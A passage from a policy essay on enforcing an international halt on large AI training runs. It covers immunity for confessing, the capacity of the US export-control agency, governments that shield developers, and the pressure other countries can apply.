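The rewards for confessing can be large. In 2016 the European Commission fined four truck makers a total of €2.93 billion for fixing prices. A fifth, MAN, had reported the cartel and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. But the cartel had lasted 14 years, so leniency doesn't guarantee a quick confession.

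Immunity for confessing gives each participant reason to fear that another will confess first. Suppose a reseller who supplied chips for a banned run faces ten years in prison and sees a 30% chance of conviction, for an expected sentence of three years. If the reseller also sees a 50% chance that someone else will confess first, which would make conviction certain, the overall risk rises to 65% and the expected sentence to six and a half years. With immunity, confessing today reduces both to zero.

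Unlike a cartel, a secret training run needs only one company, whose executives may trust each other more than competitors do. A halt should therefore offer immunity to individuals, cloud providers and investors as well as to companies. Unlike paying informants, immunity also appeals to people who are guilty themselves. To receive it, a company should have to surrender the model and every copy. Otherwise it could finish the run, use the results and confess when inspectors got close.

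### A small agency with a large job

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown, but so has its work. BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the bureau asked for $303 million and 830 positions. Congress provided $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026).

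For 2027 the bureau has asked for $450 million, less than half the $1.2 billion Tencent agreed to pay for rented chips in a single contract. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to find leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers in the request. Mondaq's *More guards, no guides* argues that the request does nothing for licensing, outreach or guidance. Under a halt, honest companies would need a lot of guidance, especially about exemptions.

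The agency has also lost 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, add that senior officials took unique expertise with them and that companies were waiting longer for licences than at any time in over 30 years. A former agent said in 2025 that most field offices had about 10 to 12 agents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS budget would mean more outreach, enforcement* (2025). In June 2025 the bureau had 12 export control officers overseas, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

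Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That would be a bad principle for enforcing a halt, because a halt that everyone obeyed would bring in no fines, and agents who had to cover their salaries with fines would have more reason to pursue paperwork errors at rich companies than a hidden cluster owned by a shell company.

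### Governments that look away

A government with enough inspectors may still not want to use them. It may depend on a large AI developer for tax revenue, military software or national prestige, and closing the company could hurt thousands of its customers. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted failures that had let drug cartels launder money, and paid $1.9 billion to avoid prosecution. Three months later the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had grown so large that they were hard to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the economy.

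Diplomacy can have the same effect. ZTE recovered because President Trump agreed to help it after an appeal from China's president, Xi Jinping. The company paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and got its American suppliers back within three months of the ban. Timura and Toussaint say export controls have become a bargaining chip, and cite the suspended Affiliates Rule as their example.

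New US Commerce Department guidance also allowed companies that had bought controlled computing equipment without a licence to keep using it until further notice, according to a June report by FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank. If a halt allowed the same, a company could finish its run on illegally bought chips while officials considered the case.

China's leaders can act quickly against a company when they want to. In November 2020 regulators suspended the share listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. But Chinese regulators have little independence from the Communist Party, so they might not punish a company that senior Party leaders protect.

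Much of the daily enforcement would fall to local governments, which want investment, jobs and a famous company in their city. Their officials may hide violations, as some in China appear to have done with air pollution. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues, found that reported particulate levels rose by 35% immediately after the central government automated monitoring, which suggests that local officials had been under-reporting them. Officials could still tamper with the automatic monitors. In Xi'an, some stuffed cotton into the equipment, and a court later jailed them.

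Beijing responded to the wider problem by sending its own inspection teams, which didn't answer to local officials. To enforce a halt, it could have data centres send their readings straight to a national office, and it could rotate inspectors between provinces. Foreign inspectors would add another check, and China already accepts some visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency to its civilian nuclear sites. Local favouritism is also a problem in the United States, where states compete for data centres with generous tax breaks.

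### What other countries can do about it

Other participants would first need to find out whether a government can't enforce the halt or doesn't want to. They could give it a specific lead, such as the address of a suspected cluster, and see how fast it acts. A government short of experts might welcome help with the search. One that keeps asking for more proof while the chips are running probably doesn't want to enforce the halt. But sharing a lead can expose an intelligence source, and an official friendly to the company might warn it. In urgent cases, participants could demand a joint inspection as they hand over the evidence.

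If the government refuses, they can impose costs. The November 2026 chip rule contains a threat of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists possible consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status for the country in the US export-control system;
- blacklisting or temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved.

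The last of these is the easiest to justify because it penalizes those who took part. Import restrictions also hurt exporters who have nothing to do with AI, though those exporters may then put pressure on their own government. The warning doesn't specify how much evasion a country may tolerate before it loses anything. A halt would need a clearer standard, such as penalizing a country that fails to search a suspected site within 48 hours of receiving credible evidence.

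Threats like this have worked elsewhere. In April 2015 the European Union warned Thailand that it might ban imports of Thai seafood, because the country was doing too little about illegal fishing by its own fleet. Thailand rewrote its fishing laws and monitored boats and ports more closely, and the EU withdrew the warning in January 2019. The reforms took nearly four years, so this kind of pressure is better at improving a country's enforcement than at stopping a particular training run.

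Sanctions are also much easier to use against Thailand than against the United States or China, which would lead the halt and could each retaliate. If the US government protected an American developer, China's most obvious response would be to let a Chinese company train too, which could end the agreement over a training run on a few hundred chips. Smaller responses would be safer. China could demand more inspections in the United States, or refuse to approve new American training permits until the developer surrendered the model.
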